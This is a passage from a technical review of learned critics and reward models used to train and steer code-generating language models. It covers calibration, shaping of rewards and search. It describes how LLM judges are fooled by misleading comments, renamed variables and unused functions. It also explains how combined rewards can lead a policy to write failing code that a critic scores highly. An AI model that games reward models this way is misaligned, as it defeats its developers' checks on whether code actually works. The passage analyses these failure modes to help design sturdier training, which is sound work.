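The ratio changed selection by at most 2.4 points and AUC by less than 0.03, but it changed ECE more than fourfold. Base rates probably explain much of this. At 1:8, only 11% of the attempts in the critic's training data succeed, but a single attempt by Max resolves 67% of the tasks, so the critic's scores are likely to be far too low. Developers could correct this by shifting all the scores, without retraining the critic. But 2:1 also gave the best calibration for Flash, which resolves only 51.6%, so base rates don't explain everything.

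Training the critic on a mix of attempts from the tested policy and from Claude raised AUC by about 0.02 for both policies, compared with training on either source alone. For Flash, the mix also gave the lowest ECE, 0.033, compared with 0.148 for Flash's attempts alone and 0.113 for Claude's alone. But for Max, the critic trained only on Max's own attempts was slightly better at both calibration and selection.

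The length of text a critic can read sets a simpler limit, because it can't select an attempt it can't score. These results are for Max:

| Context length (tokens) | Attempts the critic could score | Tasks resolved by the selected attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The last step added 1.4 points, or seven tasks, but made almost no new attempts available, so some of that gain may be due to chance.

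Context length may also explain why a critic with a good AUC can still select poorly. An older critic, trained on the SWE-Gym dataset and limited to 32,000 tokens, had an AUC of 0.776 on Flash's attempts, close to the final SWE-RM's 0.783. But the attempts it selected resolved only 51.2% of tasks, no better than a single attempt, while those SWE-RM selected resolved 62.0%.

### Training with the finished critic

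The final SWE-RM has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time, and was trained on about 100,000 attempts. Shum and colleagues used it to train a Qwen model of the same size, with 16 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Verified, training on tests plus the critic's score reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With the critic's score alone, the model improved faster at first but finished weaker, which they attribute to errors in the scores. With tests alone, it improved slowly at first and levelled off early.

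The difference of three points is 15 of 500 tasks, and the comparison has no repeated runs. Results on four other benchmarks point the same way, though (per cent):

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests plus SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
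| Poorly calibrated critic alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM alone roughly matched tests alone on all four, while the poorly calibrated critic did far worse. That critic, which is neither A nor B, learned from only 5,000 attempts, all by Claude and from one dataset, and it also had a lower AUC. Its poor results show the danger of a weak critic, but they don't show that calibration was the cause. One could test this by rescaling its scores to fix the calibration without changing AUC, then training again with the rescaled scores.

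### Comments, names and length

A critic can do well on every measure by relying on features that merely tend to accompany correct code. One can test for this by changing a program's text without changing its behaviour. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) did this with human-written solutions to contest problems and asked language models to judge whether each solution was correct. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct Python programs that the judge approved, followed by the percentage of incorrect ones that it approved.

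| Judge | Unchanged | Comment: "correct code" | Random variable names | Comment describing the wrong task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 / 36.9 | 92.2 / 49.0 | 87.3 / 44.6 | 60.5 / 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 / 36.5 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 84.3 / 48.2 | 68.8 / 23.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2 / 19.3 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 73.0 / 31.0 | 48.7 / 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0 / 16.5 | 83.3 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 18.1 | 24.5 / 7.0 |

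Adding a two-word comment to the code made every judge approve more programs, both correct and incorrect. Making the code longer had a similar effect. With eight unused functions added, Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 53% of the incorrect programs, up from 36.5%. Asking it to write test cases before judging roughly halved the average effect of the changes on incorrect programs, but lowered its accuracy on unchanged code from 71.6% to 66.8%.

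Most of these changes raise or lower the approval rates for correct and incorrect programs together. Much of the effect would cancel out if every attempt in a group had the same comment, so the problem arises when only some attempts have it.

These judges are from 2024 and early 2025, and none was trained specifically to score code. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested dedicated reward models and found a similar weakness. The first column below shows how often each model preferred the correct program in ordinary pairs, across several languages. The second shows how often it ranked a correct Python program in its top ten of 40. The third shows how often it preferred the correct program in Python pairs altered to fool a judge, where guessing gives 50%.

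| Reward model | Ordinary pairs (%) | Correct program in top ten (%) | Altered pairs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 78.6 | 55.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 86.4 | 90.2 | 57.2 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 35.5 | 63.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 96.3 | 74.5 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 97.4 | 83.0 |

Several models that did well on ordinary pairs performed close to chance on altered ones. AceCodeRM-7B scored 82.5% on pairs but ranked long lists poorly. This is the reward model that did worse than a plain binary reward in the VeRPO experiments. Themis-RM-32B was the most robust but still chose the wrong program in 17% of altered pairs.

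Paul and colleagues also found that most reward models did much worse on code from real repositories than on contest problems. Most couldn't distinguish degrees of partial correctness either, which limits their use for ranking failed programs.

For agents, the surface features include what the agent writes about its own work. Raghavendra and colleagues hid the agent's reasoning from their judge because earlier research had found that such reasoning sways the verdict. SWE-RM, by contrast, reads the whole record of the attempt.

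### Predicting what a program does

A critic would depend less on how code looks if it could work out what the code does. Language models can now do this well for short programs, but not reliably. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of small Python functions. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time on the original benchmark, but only 76% of the time on versions with renamed variables or rewritten code that behaved the same. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy barely changed, from 98% to 96%.

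Crashes were harder to predict. GPT-5.2 identified the right error for only 15% of inputs that made a function crash, and Gemini 3 Pro for 49%. Much of the difficulty came from the prompt, which asked for an output and never mentioned errors. When Spiess and colleagues changed the prompt to mention errors, the figures rose to 81% and 98%. The wording of a critic's prompt can therefore affect its results as much as the choice of model.

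Longer runs remain difficult even for newer models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, in per cent:

| Task | With reasoning | Reasoning off or minimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0 | 46.2 |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0 | 32.9 |
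| Variables partway through a loop | 65.5 | 7.8 |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5 | 12.6 |

The gap between the columns matters because many critics, including SWE-RM, give a score without writing out reasoning first. *CWM* (2025) describes a model trained on records of running programs. That model also did better with reasoning, predicting 94% of outputs correctly, compared with 67% without it. Judging whether a program is correct doesn't always require predicting its exact output, so a critic trained to judge correctness may do better than the right-hand column suggests. But a critic that can't track the values of variables through a loop will probably miss bugs that depend on them.

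Showing a critic some execution results can help. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), most reward models predicted human preferences between programs better when they saw the outputs, though a minority did worse. The effect may be small for current models. When Farrag showed reviewers the results of running the examples in the task description, the share of correct programs they rejected fell by 1.5 percentage points. With the corrected labels, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

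### A checklist

1. Hold out whole problems, or whole repositories, so that the critic can't recognise a task from its training data. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, did this for a critic that predicts whether a new unit test will run, cover more code and catch more deliberate bugs. They also built a separate test set from the output of several other language models.
2. Score programs written by the current policy, at the temperature and length used in training, and run the real tests on them. Keep the natural share of correct programs, and report precision as well as AUC.
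3. Collect enough correct programs. At a base rate of 2%, a sample of 1,000 programs contains about 20 correct ones, and an estimate that the critic approves 75% of them has a standard error of about 10 points.
4. Compare the critic with simple predictors, such as program length or the average pass rate for each problem, and check whether it beats them within single problems.
5. If the critic scores prefixes, sample several completions of each one, because the result of a single finished program is a noisy measure of its chance of success.
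6. Rename variables, add misleading comments and insert unused functions, then measure how far the scores move. Do this separately for each programming language. *Functional Entropy* (2026), for example, reports that confidence scores based on token probabilities were often confidently wrong on SQL.
7. Read a sample of the cases in which the critic and the tests disagree, and correct any faulty tests before changing the critic.
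8. Repeat the checks on fresh programs throughout training. As the policy improves, the base rate rises and the programs look less like the critic's training data. The fixed reward model in the VeRPO experiments failed only partway through training, so a single check at the start could have missed the problem.

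## Combining critic scores with test results in training

Developers can subtract a critic's score from the test result as a baseline, add it as extra reward, or multiply the policy update by it. Subtracting it as a baseline leaves the training goal unchanged, even if the critic is inaccurate. Adding or multiplying generally changes the goal, so the policy can learn the wrong behavior from the critic's errors.

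### Subtracting, adding and multiplying

Suppose a policy writes one of two programs, P or Q, with equal probability. P passes the tests and Q fails, but the critic wrongly gives P a score of 0.2 and Q a score of 0.9. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of writing P. Raising it by a small amount raises log π(P) by half that amount and lowers log π(Q) by the same, so the average policy gradient is

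½ · ½ · r(P) − ½ · ½ · r(Q) = ¼ (r(P) − r(Q)),

where r is the number that multiplies each program's gradient.

| Use of the critic | r(P) | r(Q) | Average push towards P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Subtract its average score, 0.55, from both | 0.45 | −0.55 | +0.25 |
| Add its score to the test result | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.08 |
| Add twice its score | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.10 |
| Multiply by its score, after a baseline of 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.45 | +0.14 |

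A baseline cancels out because it is the same for both programs being compared, so a critic used as a baseline may score only the prompt or the prefix before the token in question. Gorinski and colleagues' whole-program critic does not meet this requirement because it scores the program being judged.

Adding a critic's score to the reward changes the goal from passing the tests to both passing the tests and scoring well with the critic. Giving this critic's score double weight trains the policy to write the failing program.

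Multiplying the advantage by the critic's weight, as CodeRL does with its token weights, keeps the update in the right direction here. But the baseline no longer cancels, since the update would be 0.05 without the baseline. With graded rewards, the weights can also favour the worse program. If two programs have advantages of +0.5 and +0.2 and the critic weights them by 0.2 and 0.9, the worse program gets the larger update, 0.18 against 0.10.

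### A bonus that cancels itself

One way to add a critic's scores as reward without changing the goal comes from older work on agents that move through an environment, where simple bonuses often backfired. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a soccer agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and make the bonus for moving from s to s′ the change in potential:

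F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ discounts later rewards. This is potential-based shaping. For code, the states are prefixes, Φ can be a critic's score, and γ is usually 1. Let Φ₀ be the score of the prompt alone and Φₖ the score after k lines, and set the potential of every finished program to 0. The bonuses for a program of T lines then add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (0 − Φ_{T−1}) = −Φ₀.

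In the total reward, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the first one, which is the same for every program that answers the prompt. Each program's total reward is therefore its test result minus a constant, so the ranking of all policies is unchanged. *HarnessMDP* (2026) states this version of the theorem, with no discount and a fixed end.

The table compares the earlier program with a wrong index to one that makes the same good start and passes.

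| | First part | Second part | Last part | Test result | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails (0.05 → 0.40 → 0.10 → end) | +0.35 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Passes (0.05 → 0.40 → 0.70 → end) | +0.35 | +0.30 | −0.70 | 1 | +0.95 |

The totals differ by exactly 1, as the test results do. This would hold for any potentials, however inaccurate. If the critic had given the wrong index a score of 0.95, the failing program would have gained 0.55 there and lost 0.95 at the end. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of bonus for moving between states can change the best policy.

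Potential-based shaping is closely related to subtracting a baseline. If a token gets credit for all the rewards from that point on, its total credit is R − Φ(prefix before the token), the test result minus a baseline. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved a similar result for Q-learning, where an agent keeps a table of expected rewards. An agent that receives the shaping bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with Φ added to its table.

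Initializing the table with Φ resembles initializing PPO's value function with the line critic, as Dai and colleagues did. But Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that Wiewiora's exact equivalence doesn't extend to neural networks.

### Conditions and costs

The guarantee fails if the potential is not zero at the end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one to subtract the final potential. The total becomes R + Φ(end) − Φ₀, so the reward now includes the critic's score for the finished program. A polished program that fails the tests but has a final critic score of 0.9 would receive almost as much reward as an awkward but correct program with a final score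 of 0.

Sources differ on whether the guarantee holds if the critic keeps learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) says it survives a changing potential, while *Length Value Model* (2026) says it no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. The condition in Bahrpeyma's review resolves most of this disagreement. The value added to the reward for reaching a state must be the same value subtracted on leaving it. Developers can meet this condition by scoring each finished program with a single version of the critic and updating the critic afterwards.

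Shaping bonuses affect training only if the algorithm credits tokens separately. If GRPO instead adds up each attempt's rewards and compares the totals, shaping has no effect, because it adds the same constant to every total in the group and subtracting the group average removes it.

The guarantee also limits how much a critic can guide exploration. If the policy can't solve a problem, every program it writes has the same total reward, and the shaped updates average out to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues that in tasks with a distant goal, a bonus that leaves total rewards unchanged can't steer exploration for long. Its method therefore gives up the guarantee and leaves the final potentials in place. Developers who want a critic to guide the policy on problems it never solves have to accept some change in the training objective.

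Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, use differences in potential to train agents on code repositories, with no learned critic. A second sandbox repeats each of the agent's edits and runs the tests while the agent carries on working, which added only about two seconds of waiting on average. For bug repairs, the test potential is

Φ = p − 0.1 · (1 if any passing test has broken) − 0.5 · b,

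where p is the share of target tests fixed so far and b is the share of previously passing tests now broken. A smaller potential measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found and read. The two have weights of 0.2 and 0.05, so an edit that fixes one of two target tests earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

This system follows the idea of the theorem without meeting its conditions. The final potential isn't zero, and each action's bonus also includes a fifth of the later changes in potential, discounted by 10% per step. Suppose an agent breaks something, which lowers the potential by d, and repairs it in the next step. The repair gets +d, while the break gets −0.82d instead of −d. The break is still penalized, but the two bonuses no longer cancel. The bonuses are also small compared with the outcome advantage, which ranges from −1 to 1.

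### Averaging line scores

When Dai and colleagues added their critic's line scores as reward, they used the scores themselves rather than the changes between them. Each line of a T-line program earns 1/T times its score, so the program's bonus is the average of its line scores. The table compares this with shaping for two five-line programs, assuming a critic that reproduces the labels exactly. For shaping, the scores become potentials of 1 for a good prefix and 0 for a bad one, and the prompt has a potential of 1.

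| Program | Line scores | Average | Changes in potential | Total change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error only in the last line | +1, +1, +1, +1, −1 | +0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 | −1 |
| Error from the first line on | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1.0 | −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 |

Both programs fail the tests, but averaging gives them totals that differ by 1.6, which rewards the policy for failing late. Shaping gives them the same total and places each penalty on the line where the program went wrong. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes the same pattern as an ideal for scoring proofs, with a drop at the first error and nothing after it.

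A preference for late failures can be useful, since a program with one bad line is often closer to a solution. But it also makes the reward depend on length. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses for each step can favour longer attempts, and Dai and colleagues divided by T because a policy could otherwise collect reward by writing extra lines. The division keeps the bonus between −1 and 1 but doesn't fully remove the incentive. Five more harmless lines before the error would raise the first program's average from +0.6 to +0.8.

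### Keeping the test result in charge

When a bonus from the critic could change the training goal, developers can at least make it too small to outweigh a test result. Dai and colleagues multiply the critic's average line score by 0.25 if the program fails and by 0.025 if it passes. They chose these weights so that the critic guides the policy when it has no solution and interferes as little as possible when it has one.

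For SWE-RM, the reward model for repository agents, Shum and colleagues add a score s between 0 and 1 to a base that depends on the outcome:

reward = 1 + s if the attempt resolves the issue, −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish, and 0 + s otherwise.

| System | Reward for a failure | Reward for a pass | Smallest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dai and colleagues | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.975 to 1.025 | 0.725 |
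| Shum and colleagues, finished attempts | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 |

In both systems, a failed attempt can't receive a higher reward than one that passes, although SWE-RM's formula allows a tie in the extreme case. An unfinished attempt can still receive up to 0.5 more than a finished one that fails.

Ranking every pass above every failure doesn't guarantee that the policy that passes more often gets the higher average reward. Suppose policy A passes 20% of the time and policy B passes 10%. The critic gives both policies' passes 0.8, but it gives A's failures 0.2 and B's failures 0.6. Under SWE-RM's formula, A averages 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.52 and B averages 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.72, so training would favour B. Dai and colleagues' weights don't prevent this either. With the same scores converted to their scale of −1 to 1, A averages 0.08 and B averages 0.15. A policy that could solve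 every problem would still do best, but on hard problems it may be easier to write failing code that the critic scores highly than to write code that passes.

Standardising rewards within a group, as GRPO does, weakens the bound further. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, their rewards differ only in the critic's bonuses. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight on those bonuses, so weights of 0.25 and 0.0025 give the same advantages. The bound limits the critic's influence only in groups with mixed results. This applies to Shum and colleagues, whose algorithm standardises within groups, but not to Dai and colleagues, who used PPO.

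Masud and colleagues found that researchers commonly combine rewards in software tasks with a fixed weighted sum, and rarely report putting the parts on a common scale first. They advise against any sum in which a learned score can make up for failed tests. ReCode avoids this by adding its reasoning score only when the program passes. Masud and colleagues also recommend reporting the rank correlation between a learned score and the test results. ExecuCritic calculates that correlation during training and uses it to set the critic's weight.

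### ExecuCritic's gate

In ExecuCritic, the policy and the critic share a frozen language model, but each has its own small set of added trainable parameters. For each problem, the policy writes eight programs and a sandbox runs them. The critic reads each program, writes a short critique and ends with a verdict of "pass" or "fail". Its score is the probability it assigns to "pass". Cao and He found that the scores were better calibrated when the critic wrote a critique first than when it produced a number directly.

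The critic then trains on the same eight programs. Its loss has three parts:

L = −log p(correct verdict) + 0.5 · max(0, 0.2 − (s⁺ − s⁻)) − 0.2 · log p(failure type).

The first part of the critic's loss trains it to predict the test result. The second penalises the critic unless it scores a passing program (s⁺) at least 0.2 higher than a failing program from the same group (s⁻). This discourages the critic from giving every program nearly the same score. The third applies only to failing programs and trains the critic to identify the type of failure the sandbox reported, such as a syntax error, a timeout or a wrong answer.

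The policy's advantage for attempt i is

Ãᵢ = Aᵢ + 0.5 · ρ · Sᵢ,

where Aᵢ is GRPO's usual advantage from the tests, Sᵢ is the critic's score standardised in the same way, and ρ is the rank correlation between scores and test results in the group. The factor ρ is the gate. It is high if the critic ranks the passing programs above the failing ones, and zero if the rankings are unrelated. If the critic has them the wrong way round, ρ is negative and reverses its scores.

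For example, the invented critic X from the previous section gave the three programs for problem 2 scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the invented critic Y gave them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 0.87 for X and 0 for Y.

| Program | Test result | Tests only | With X | With Y | With Y, no gate (ρ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | Pass | +0.71 | +1.11 | +0.71 | +1.13 |
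| e | Pass | +0.71 | +0.91 | +0.71 | 0.00 |
| f | Fail | −1.41 | −2.02 | −1.41 | −1.13 |

Without the gate, Y would cancel all the encouragement for the correct program e. With it, Y has no effect.

However, the gate doesn't bound ExecuCritic's bonus. Suppose seven of eight programs pass the tests, and the critic scores six of them near 1 but scores the seventh and the failing program near 0. The seventh program gets +0.38 from the tests and about −0.50 from the critic, so training makes a correct program less likely.

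### ExecuCritic's results

Cao and He trained Qwen3-8B with ExecuCritic for 400 updates, using eight attempts per problem, and compared it with GRPO trained on test results alone, using 16 attempts. Averaged over six programming benchmarks, ExecuCritic scored 48.3% and GRPO 44.9%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repository repairs, the scores were 18.3% and 14.6%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite improved by a similar amount, from 45.9% to 49.2% on the six benchmarks. Cao and He repeated the main comparison with three random seeds, and the 95% confidence intervals for the gains all exclude zero. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the gain was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.5. ExecuCritic also reached GRPO's final accuracy after about 240 updates.

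They then changed one part at a time:

| Version | Six-benchmark average (%) | SWE-bench Lite (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ExecuCritic | 48.3 | 18.3 |
| One round of refinement instead of up to three | 46.9 | 16.8 |
| No training on failure types | 46.7 | 16.4 |
| Reward model that gives only a score | 46.5 | 16.0 |
| No margin between passing and failing programs | 46.3 | 16.1 |
| Critic trained first, then the policy | 46.2 | 15.9 |
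| No gate (ρ = 1) | 46.0 | 15.8 |
| No critic score in the advantage | 45.2 | 15.0 |

The critic's score adds 3.1 points to the six-benchmark average. Without the gate it adds 0.8, so most of the gain depends on the gate. The versions that scored between 46.0% and 46.9% are too close to rank with confidence, because Cao and He report repeated runs only for the main comparison.

Some of ExecuCritic's 3.4-point gain over GRPO comes from how it solves problems after training. For each benchmark problem, the policy writes eight programs, the critic ranks them, and the sandbox runs the top three. If none passes, the policy tries again with the critic's comments, for up to three rounds. With one round, the average falls to 46.9%, and that result still uses the critic's ranking, so the size of the gain from training alone is unclear. Cao and He define the sandbox as running the hidden tests. If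 it also runs them in this loop, a problem counts as solved when any of several programs passes, which is easier than solving it with one.

Cao and He also measured the critic's reliability against three alternatives:

| Critic | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Spearman correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted model, no training | 0.213 | 0.246 | 0.604 | 0.31 |
| Critic trained to rerank programs | 0.124 | 0.184 | 0.675 | 0.52 |
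| Reward model that gives only a score | 0.108 | 0.171 | 0.689 | 0.54 |
| ExecuCritic | 0.061 | 0.137 | 0.728 | 0.71 |

ExecuCritic's critic is best on every measure, but the last two columns are inconsistent. If the results are pass or fail and the scores have no ties, an AUC of 0.728 allows a Spearman correlation of at most 0.39. The AUC values for the prompted model, the reranker and ExecuCritic are also identical to those Cao and He report for a different task, choosing which generated tests to rely on. At least one column probably describes different data, so it is hard to tell how well the critic separates correct programs from incorrect ones.

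### What the gate can't do

ExecuCritic's equations give every token of a program the same advantage Ãᵢ, as GRPO does, although Cao and He attribute the gains to better credit assignment. The critic therefore makes the reward denser between attempts, but not within a program. Its written critique may identify the faulty part, but the policy receives that information only during refinement, not through the advantage.

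The gate is also weakest on hard problems. Pass-or-fail results leave many attempts tied, so ρ stays below 1 even for a critic that ranks every pass above every failure. In a group of eight attempts, such a critic gets a ρ of 0.87 if four pass but only 0.58 if one does. Chance also matters more when only one passes, because a critic that scores at random would rank that attempt first one time in eight and get the same 0.58.

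If all eight attempts fail, the test results don't vary, so their correlation with the critic's scores is undefined. The only safe setting for the gate is then zero. The advantages from the tests are also zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The critic could still rank the eight failures, but the group contains no passing program to check its ranking against.

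## Using a critic while code is being generated

After training, developers can still use a critic to get better programs from a fixed policy. They can use its scores to choose which unfinished program the policy continues, which failed program it repairs and which finished programs to run. A wrong score does less damage here than in training because it spoils one answer without changing the policy.

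### Critic sampling in CodeRL

CodeRL included an early version of this in 2022, called critic sampling. Descriptions of programming problems often contain a few example tests, while the hidden tests that decide the final result are more thorough. Critic sampling uses the example tests like this:

1. The policy writes 200 programs, and a sandbox runs them on the example tests.
2. If some pass, a critic gives every prefix of each passing program a probability of success. CodeRL keeps the program up to its highest-scored token and discards the rest. If the part it keeps contains a token that the critic thinks more likely to lead to failure than success, CodeRL cuts there instead.
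3. The policy continues from these beginnings until it has written 200 new programs.
4. If no program passes in step 1, the critic picks the most promising failure. A separate repair model receives the problem, the program and the type of error, and writes 200 new versions. These then go through the same refinement.

If the critic's scores at four successive tokens are 0.55, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.48, for example, the policy restarts after the third.

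Rewriting a program that has passed the example tests makes sense because those tests miss many cases. One of CodeRL's programs found the greatest common divisor of two factorials by computing both, which was correct but too slow for large inputs. After refinement, the program computed only the smaller factorial and passed the hidden tests.

Le and colleagues measured the effect on the 5,000 APPS test problems. The last column, 1@1000, is the success rate when the system generates 1,000 programs and submits only one, chosen from those that pass the example tests. All figures are percentages.

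| Procedure | Pass@200 | Pass@1000 | 1@1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No critic sampling | 12.12 | 17.78 | 7.71 |
| Refining only | 13.52 | 19.36 | 7.83 |
| Refining and repairing | 14.38 | 20.98 | 8.48 |

Critic sampling raised pass@1000 by 3.2 points, meaning the policy wrote a correct program for 160 more problems. It raised 1@1000 by only 0.8 points, because filtering with the example tests often failed to select a correct program.

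It is unclear how much of the gain came from the critic. Refining and repairing both generate extra programs, and no variant tested the critic's choices against random cut points or randomly chosen failures. Repairing the critic's top four failures gave 20.62%, too close to the result for repairing only the first to show that the critic's ranking mattered. This critic also learned from whole programs, so its scores for single tokens have the same weakness as the token weights CodeRL used in training.

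### Scoring prefixes during a search

CodeRL scores prefixes only after the policy has finished the program, but a search can use a critic to score them while the program is being written. In a simple version, the policy proposes several next lines for each prefix, the critic scores every extended prefix, and the search keeps the highest-scoring few.

A gentler method changes the policy's probabilities without dropping anything:

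new probability ∝ π(continuation | prefix) · exp(β · V),

where V is the critic's value for the extended prefix and β sets its influence. Suppose the policy gives two possible lines probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the critic gives them values of 0.2 and 0.6. With β = 3, the new probabilities are 0.41 and 0.59. With β = 10 they are 0.04 and 0.96, which is close to dropping the first line altogether.

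Scoring every possible next token would be far too slow. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025), which studies general text rather than code, computes separate values only for the policy's top k tokens. Even with k = 10, a 300-token program needs 3,000 scores, while scoring four candidates for each line of a 15-line program needs only 60. The same paper found that adjusting probabilities for blocks of text instead of single tokens could simplify its method. For code, a line is a natural block, since half a line often gives a critic little to judge. Longer blocks need fewer scores but waste more tokens when a mistake early in the block goes unnoticed.

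Frequent scoring also gives the critic more chances to reject a good prefix. If the search keeps a good prefix with probability 0.95 at each of 20 lines, and the errors are independent, the prefix survives to the end only 36% of the time. Keeping several branches helps, unless the critic makes the same mistake about all of them.

A search can also drop a good prefix because the critic predicts the wrong quantity. A value function predicts the average result, but a search that makes many attempts needs only one good result. *MaxCode* (2026), which searches for faster versions of existing programs, trains its value function to predict the best reward that the search can reach. Suppose every rewrite of program A runs 1.5 times as fast as the original. Nine in ten rewrites of program B bring no speed-up, but the tenth runs four times as fast. The average speed-up is 1.5 for A and 1.3 for B, so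 an ordinary value function would score A higher, but a search with enough attempts should expand B. Dai and colleagues' line labels also suit search better than an average would, because they count a prefix as good if any of 20 completions passes.

### Going back one line

*SemGuard* (Wang, Sun et al., 2025) scores the partial program after every line, starting with the second. The critic is a version of DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters. If the score is above 0.5, generation continues. Otherwise SemGuard deletes the latest line, makes that line's first token less likely and has the policy generate the line again. It accepts the first attempt that scores above 0.5. If none does within a fixed number of tries, it keeps the attempt with the highest score.

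SemGuard builds its critic's training data from pairs of submissions by the same programmer, one correct and one incorrect, whose text overlaps by more than 90%. It cuts both programs after the line where the incorrect one goes wrong. If several lines differ, a language model identifies the faulty one. This gives the critic two nearly identical prefixes with opposite labels, so it can't separate them by recognising an easy problem or a tidy style.

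In one example, the policy wrote `C = []` as line 5 and the critic scored the prefix 0.38. The next attempt, `for i in s:`, scored 0.76, and generation continued. Creating an empty list is rarely a mistake, so the critic may have rejected a line that a correct program could have used. SemGuard keeps the original line among the candidates, which limits the damage from such false alarms. However, if line 3 contains a mistake and the score drops only at line 7, SemGuard rewrites line 7 and cannot go back to fix line 3.

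Wang and colleagues report that SemGuard raised CodeLlama-7B's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench by 48.9% and StarCoder2-7B's on MBPP by 11.1%. These appear to be relative gains, so the first could be only a few percentage points if the model solves few LiveCodeBench problems. On SemGuard's own dataset, SemGuard also produced 19.9% fewer semantic errors (programs that run but give wrong results) than ROCODE. ROCODE also goes back and rewrites code, but it checks for semantic errors only after running the finished program and chooses where to restart based on the policy's uncertainty. In one case, the error was in line 10 but ROCODE restarted from line 3, discarding correct code.

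### Running unfinished programs

Execution can guide generation too, if the system first turns the prefix into something that runs. *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation* (Lavon, Katz and Wolf, 2025) does this at the start of each new line. The policy writes several possible continuations, each a few lines long. If one doesn't parse, the system adds a do-nothing `pass` statement or removes lines from the end until it parses. It then runs each version on the tests and records the variable values, return values and errors.

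The policy sees these records in its prompt when it writes the next line. For each token, the system compares the probability with the records, p₁, to the probability without them, p₀, and exaggerates the difference:

new probability ∝ p₀ · (p₁ / p₀)^γ.

If a token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and its only alternative falls from 0.8 to 0.6, setting γ = 2 raises the token's probability further, to 0.64. The policy itself interprets what happened, so no critic is involved.

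With DeepSeek-V3, this method solved 96.6% of MBPP and 58.2% of CodeContests. But it solved only 73.0% of MBPP-ET, which has the same problems as MBPP with more tests. The method runs the supplied tests throughout generation, tries many settings and returns the first program that passes, so some of its MBPP solutions probably pass those few tests without being correct in general. Lavon and colleagues report that the best earlier method solved 65.8% of MBPP-ET.

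The method also needs tests that run quickly. Sampling three continuations at each of ten lines requires 30 runs of the test suite for one setting. That is practical for a short function, but at 120 seconds per run it would take an hour, and scoring with a critic would be much faster.

### Ranking programs before running them

Suppose a policy writes eight patches for a code repository and each takes 120 seconds to test. Testing them one after another takes 960 seconds. Testing only the critic's top three takes 360 seconds but misses any correct patch ranked lower. Developers can avoid that by testing patches in ranked order until one passes. If exactly one patch is correct, finding it takes 540 seconds on average in random order, but 240 seconds if the critic ranks it second. If no patch is correct, testing still takes 960 seconds. With eight sandboxes running in parallel, all the tests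 finish in 120 seconds, so ranking saves computing costs but no time.

ExecuCritic, whose critic trains alongside the policy, uses the top-three rule. Cao and He compared it with other methods under fixed limits on the number of sandbox runs per problem. The figures are average pass rates on six benchmarks, in per cent, with Qwen3-8B:

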